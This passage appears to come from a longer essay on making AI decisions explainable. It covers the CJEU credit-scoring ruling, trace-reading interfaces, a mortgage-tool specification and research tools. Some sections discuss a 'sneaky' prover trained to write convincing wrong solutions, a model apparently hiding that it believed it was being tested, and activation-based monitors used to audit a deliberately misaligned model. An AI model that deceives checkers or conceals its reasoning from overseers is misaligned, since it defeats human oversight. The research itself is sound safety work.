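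This is a clear example of a company treating communication as a separate task, but it doesn't show that users understand more. The companies also have other reasons for hiding or shortening traces. Anthropic mentions preventing misuse and starting the visible answer sooner, and Kilpatrick wanted a cleaner app. Readers in the study by Bhambri and colleagues found summaries easier to follow than raw traces, but the researchers had those summaries made for the study.

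### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in court documents, because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She failed it although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and she took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority.

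Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court found Dun & Bradstreet had not given this information to an individual referred to as CK. A court in Vienna then asked the EU Court of Justice what the information has to include.

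The Court answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's personal data to reach the result, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

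Handing over a formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because the Court considers neither of them concise and intelligible enough. An invented example shows what a customer would be missing. Suppose a company refuses anyone whose score $s$ is below zero, where

$$s = -1.2 + 0.04\,m - 0.9\,d,$$

Here $m$ is the number of months at the current address and $d$ is the number of late payments. A customer can't tell from the formula alone which numbers the company used for her. If the company also tells her that $m = 30$ and $d = 1$, she can work out that $s = -0.9$, which gives her a sound argument that the rule required a refusal. But a customer who is bad at algebra may get nothing from that argument, and a real formula could have hundreds of terms.

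A letter could instead tell her: "We counted one late payment and 30 months at your address. Without the late payment, we would have accepted you." Both sentences are true of the formula, since without the late payment the score would be exactly zero. If the late payment was someone else's, she knows what to dispute. The Court suggested this kind of explanation, in which the company tells people how far different data would have changed the result. People in the study by Ahn and colleagues also tended to want this kind of explanation after an imaginary loan refusal.

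The company can still protect its trade secrets. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, whose translated title is misleading, explains that the company doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a company that thinks the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

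The judgment combines two of the standards that apply to a model's explanation, faithfulness ("actually applied") and audience fit ("concise" and "intelligible"). The right to an explanation doesn't require the company's reasoning to be good, but a customer who thinks the reasoning is bad can use the explanation to challenge it.

CK's case did not involve a language model, and the Court did not rule on reasoning traces. In principle, a credit company can look up which data its scoring program used and recalculate the score with different data. If a language model had refused the contract, its readable trace might contain reasons that played no part in the refusal. Sending that trace to the customer would then seem not to meet the requirement to explain what the company actually applied. The company would have better evidence if it ran the model repeatedly with and without the late payment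 and compared the decisions.

The judgment also can't show how well such explanations work in practice. Researchers could test this by giving customers letters that explain decisions based on wrong data, then counting how many customers find the mistake.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a related right. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right can apply when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

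People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but the EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. The delay doesn't obviously cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties, but the article depends on the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

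## Tools that separate working out an answer from explaining it

Companies that summarise reasoning traces already use one model to answer and another to describe how the first reached its answer. Researchers have divided the work in other ways. Some rearrange a finished trace for a reader, and some make the answer and the explanation draw on the same record. Others train models to write solutions that are easy to check, and still others translate activity inside the network into text.

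### Interfaces that rearrange a trace

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is an interface for reading long reasoning traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorts the lines of DeepSeek-R1's traces into four phases (defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it, and giving the final answer) and writes a one-sentence summary of each. Readers see the summaries first and can click through to the original lines. One layout shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other shows them on a timeline where longer phases take up more room.

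Eighteen people, 11 of them from computer science or engineering, each read three traces, one in each of the two layouts and one as plain text. The problems were easy. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total.

| Result (medians, or number of people out of 18) | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's summary of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
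| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Preferred this version | 1 | 11 | 6 |

Participants found the new layouts easier and nearly all preferred them, but there is less evidence that the layouts improved their understanding. Their very small error in estimating the amount of checking is misleading, because both layouts displayed that figure. It was 65.3% for Natalia's clips and 88.3% for a reading question, so anyone who rounded it to the nearest whole percentage would be off by exactly 0.3 points. Participants may also have written better summaries because they could borrow from Gemini's. Finding the step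 where the model became confident took more reading, and participants did worse at this with the timeline than with plain text.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag to help people find mistakes in a model's reasoning. It marks suspicious sentences in red and draws arcs from them to later sentences that rely on them. A language model first picks out the sentences that make a checkable claim and identifies the premises of each. A fact-checking program then searches the web for evidence. For logical steps, a language model translates the premises and conclusion into formulas, which a program called Z3 checks.

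In their example, a trace gives 1992 as the launch year of the Hubble Space Telescope and then subtracts 1992 from 2025 to find how many years have passed. The launch was in 1990, so the first step is false, but the second follows from it. Checking facts and logic separately shows the reader which step to correct.

Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's error detection on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences that people had labelled. On average, ReasonDiag caught 80.1% of the wrong sentences, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt caught 65.8%, and 43.2% of its flags were right. At these averages, in a trace with 20 wrong sentences, ReasonDiag would find 16 of them among about 52 flags, and GPT-5 would find 13 among about 30. ReasonDiag would therefore find three more errors but raise about 19 more false alarms.

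Chen and colleagues accept this drawback because a reader who can't rely on the flags has to search the whole trace. Nearly half the false alarms arose because the tool misjudged an early step and so flagged later ones too. The logical check also flags any unstated assumption, even one as obvious as the premise missing from "The heating's on".

Sixteen people from a university then used ReasonDiag on two faulty traces. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. One, a mathematics undergraduate, traced a wrong result to a subtraction in which the model borrowed from the thousands digit but didn't reduce it. But nobody did the same tasks with plain text, and the paper reports participants' ratings, not how many errors they found. Because both traces contained errors, the interviews also can't show whether false alarms would make people reject a correct solution.

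Neither interface tests faithfulness, and Felder and colleagues say that ReTrace makes no claim about it. ReasonDiag's red arcs show which steps the written argument relies on, but the model may have relied on others, since links of this kind were a poor guide to causal influence in *ReasoningFlow*.

### Explanations from a shared record

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, trained models to write a compact record $r$ of their decisions before doing anything else. The model then receives a command to answer or to explain, and it writes the answer $y$ and the explanation $e$ in separate runs:

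$$y \sim p(y \mid x, r), \qquad e \sim p(e \mid x, r).$$

Neither text can copy the other, so any agreement beyond chance must come from the question $x$ or the record.

Cahlik and colleagues trained five models on 2,000 examples of each of two tasks and tested them on 200 more. The first task was to imitate an invented procedure for approving mortgages. One applicant's record is "1,0,0,0,1", and the answer is that the mortgage is issued. The explanation turns the first four digits into sentences: the loan-to-value ratio is above 79%, the income is below $110,000, the applicant is no older than 34, and the debt-to-income ratio is at most 40%. The second task was to follow a random decision tree, a chain of up to seven yes-or-no tests on two numbers. The table gives the range across the five models.

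| Task | Record? | Correct answers (%) | Explanations that reach the correct decision (%) | Answer and explanation agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | No | 45.0–52.0 | 97.5–99.5 | 43.5–50.5 |
| Decision tree | Yes | 71.5–87.5 | 71.5–87.5 | 99.5–100 |
| Mortgages | No | 81.0–86.5 | 93.5–99.0 | 82.0–87.5 |
| Mortgages | Yes | 97.0–100 | 97.0–100 | 100 |

Without a record, the models had to answer immediately, so their answers on the decision tree were no better than coin tosses. Their explanations went through the tree step by step and nearly always reached the right decision. About half of the explanations were therefore good arguments for a decision the model had not made, and could not explain its answer.

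With a record, the two texts almost always agreed, but the explanations were less accurate because they repeated the record's mistakes. This is better for an auditor who wants to know how the model decided, but someone who only wants the right decision would be better off with the old explanations.

Cahlik and colleagues also flipped decisions at random in one model's records, and almost all the changes carried over to the explanations and answers. This is good evidence that both depend on the record. But the record ends with the final decision, so the model could copy its answer from that decision and ignore the rest. In that case, the reasons in the explanation would be the real ones only if the earlier decisions had determined the final one when the model wrote the record. A researcher could check this by flipping an early decision and having the model rewrite the rest of the record.

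The method is also hard to extend beyond such tasks. Here a simple program made every decision, so the researchers knew what the record should contain and could train the models on correct examples. Nobody has such records for most legal or medical questions. A model that wrote its own record could leave out a hint that had influenced it, as models do in ordinary traces. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether applicants would understand the explanations.

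### Training solutions to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier tried to make the solution itself easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), they trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover earns a reward for solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, provided they are correct when it plays the "helpful" role and incorrect when it plays the "sneaky" role. Each round first trains the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and then trains the prover against the new verifier.

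Let $v$ be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Let $q$ be 1 if the solution suits the role, meaning correct for the helpful prover and incorrect for the sneaky one, and 0 otherwise. The reward $r(v, q)$ must satisfy two conditions:

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \text{ if } v_1 > v_2.$$

A simple reward that satisfies both is $q(1+v)$. The helpful prover would receive 1.9 for a correct solution scored 0.9, 1.3 for a correct solution scored 0.3, and nothing for an incorrect one, however convincing. The sneaky role stops the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality, such as a confident tone, because the sneaky prover learns to imitate them.

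Training a model only to get correct answers made it the most accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check. The game produced solutions that were easier to check, but the resulting model was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, though still more accurate than the starting model. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". Training against a small model also affected how well people could check solutions. Over the rounds, they became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training had also produced a model that was better at deceiving people.

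The method needs problems with known answers, and the reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out counts as correct. The method also does not measure faithfulness, or whether the written solution reflects how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets someone check a solution, from explainability, which gives an account of the model's reasoning whether or not that reasoning is correct. They note that a model can have either without the other.

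One way to avoid the loss of accuracy would be to leave the solver alone and train a second model to rewrite its solutions for the checker. The rewriter's reward would need care. If the rewriter earned $v$ for any convincing text that kept the solver's answer, it would learn to make wrong answers convincing too, which is the sneaky prover's job. On problems with known answers, developers could use this reward instead:

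$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} v & \text{if the solver's answer is correct,} \\ 1 - v & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A rewriter that noticed a mistake would then do best by making the mistake obvious. But the new text would be the rewriter's own argument, so it would be even weaker evidence of how the solver reached its answer.

### Translating activity inside the network into text

All these tools depend on what a model writes, and that text may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's traces less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

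Another source of information is the network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between reading text and writing it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate these into English with two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training makes the recovered numbers as close as possible to the originals, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) expresses as minimising

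$$\mathbb{E}_h\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[1 - \cos(\mathrm{AR}(z), h)\big].$$

AV is the verbaliser, AR is the reconstructor, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true. If the verbaliser wrote "a teacher is speaking" whenever the model was working on a triangle, the reconstructor could learn the code and recover the numbers well, just as a reader could learn to recover the Catalan numbers from a list with 10 added to each entry.

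*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes two features of the training that make such codes less likely. Both models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote, and the training then discourages descriptions that the reconstructor can use but people can't understand. The summaries also affect how the descriptions sound. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that Claude wrote them by imagining what a model's thoughts would sound like. A description that sounds like an inner voice is therefore weak evidence that the model has one.

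The descriptions seem to carry real information. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations to form analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", where the target is "queen". The descriptions mostly named the target and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. No input text had produced the combined activation, so the verbaliser can't have been merely summarising a text.

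Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to look for problems and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. In a harder test, automated investigators had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Dubach reports that investigators with the tool succeeded only 12–15% of the time, though this was four to five times as often as those without it.

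*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) warns that such descriptions can be incomplete or false. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tests them on checkable facts, such as the native language of a person who wrote an English essay. But even a correct description shows only that the information was present in the network. An activation could encode a professor's opinion that had no effect on the answer, so an auditor would still need a hint test.

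A related tool, the Activation Oracle, answers a reader's question about an activation. This should suit readers better than a general description because an auditor can ask directly about the professor. However, its answers can also be wrong.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are more useful for deciding what to test than for explaining to a customer why a model refused her application.

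### A specification for a mortgage tool

Suppose a lender uses a language model to recommend whether to issue a mortgage, and a loan officer makes the final decision. The specification should first name the readers and their questions. The applicant wants to know which facts about her led to a refusal, so that she can correct or change them. The loan officer wants to know whether the recommendation follows from the lending rules. An auditor wants to know what besides those rules affects the recommendation.

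The lender should keep the record separate from the messages to these readers. The record would contain the application, the rules, the full trace, the recommendation and the results of running the model again with different facts. Developers should not train the trace on readers' ratings, since that would encourage the model to leave out reasons that readers dislike. For each fact $j$ in an application $x$, the lender can estimate

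$$\Delta_j = P(\text{refuse} \mid x) - P(\text{refuse} \mid x^{(j)}),$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is the same application with that fact changed. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 96 of 100 runs. With a higher income, it does so in 30 runs, and with a different postcode, in 61. If the trace mentions only income, a letter based on the trace would hide the effect of the postcode. The lender should then fix the model, and any explanation of the refusal has to mention the postcode.

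Changing one fact at a time can miss causes. If a low income and a missed payment are each enough for a refusal, the decision stays the same when only one of them is corrected. Testing ten facts singly and in pairs would take 55 variations, or 5,500 runs at 100 runs per variation. The lender might do this for a sample of applications and test only the main facts in the rest.

The applicant should also be able to ask follow-up questions. If she asks what would have happened with an income of $90,000, the tool should run the model again with that figure, because a model that has only the letter would have to guess. The lender should add the result to the record so that later answers are consistent with it.

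These are the tests the lender would need:

| What the lender tests | On whom or what | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity: does the recommendation follow from the rules and the facts? | The record | Share of records in which a rule-checking program finds a wrong step |
| Faithfulness: did the stated reasons affect the recommendation? | The model | Change in the refusal rate when the lender alters facts, including ones the trace doesn't mention |
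| Accuracy of the message | Each letter and the record | False claims, and omissions of facts this reader must not miss |
| Audience fit for applicants | Applicants, half of whom get a letter based on one wrong fact | Share who find the wrong fact, and share who dispute a correct one |
| Audience fit for loan officers | Officers who see right and wrong recommendations | Share of wrong ones they reject and right ones they accept |
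| Audience fit for auditors | Auditors who see altered applications | Accuracy at predicting the model's recommendation |
| Clarity and tone | Applicants | Ratings from 1 to 5 |

For each outcome test with readers, a comparison group should get the original trace or a short worked solution. Otherwise the lender can't tell whether the separate message is worth the trouble. The groups also need to be large enough. If applicants find the wrong fact 60% of the time with the trace and 75% with the letter, the number of people in each group should be about

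$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \cdot 0.40 + 0.75 \cdot 0.25)}{(0.75 - 0.60)^2} \approx 149.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The ReTrace test had 18 participants and the ReasonDiag test had 16, although ReTrace needed fewer than it otherwise would have because each person tried every version.

### One text or two

One objection to this design is that a separate explainer can write a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with the decision, much as GPT-3 could explain answers it had not chosen. An explainer that sees only the question and the answer can do little more than make up a plausible reason.

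The mortgage tool reduces this risk by checking every claim against the record, but it can't reveal a cause that nobody tested. If surnames affect the model's output and the lender never tests different ones, the letter could pass every check and still omit a real cause. The facts that a letter must keep should also include any serious disagreement between runs, so that rewriting doesn't remove it.

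One could argue for keeping a single text, because the model had its written working available when it answered and, on hard problems, must have used it in some way. A letter written afterwards played no part in producing the answer, though the tool can link each sentence of the letter to the relevant part of the record, much as ReTrace links its summaries to the original lines.

But a single text gives less protection than this suggests, because a reasoning trace can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Making the text easy to check may also make the answers less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. If newer models need to write down less of their reasoning, the connection between the text and the answer will weaken further.

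Using one text as both the working and the explanation makes most sense when the working is short. Readers located more of the planted errors in plain step-by-step solutions than in the other formats. A loan officer who has to check four lines of arithmetic should get just those four lines, unless tests show that officers do better with something else.
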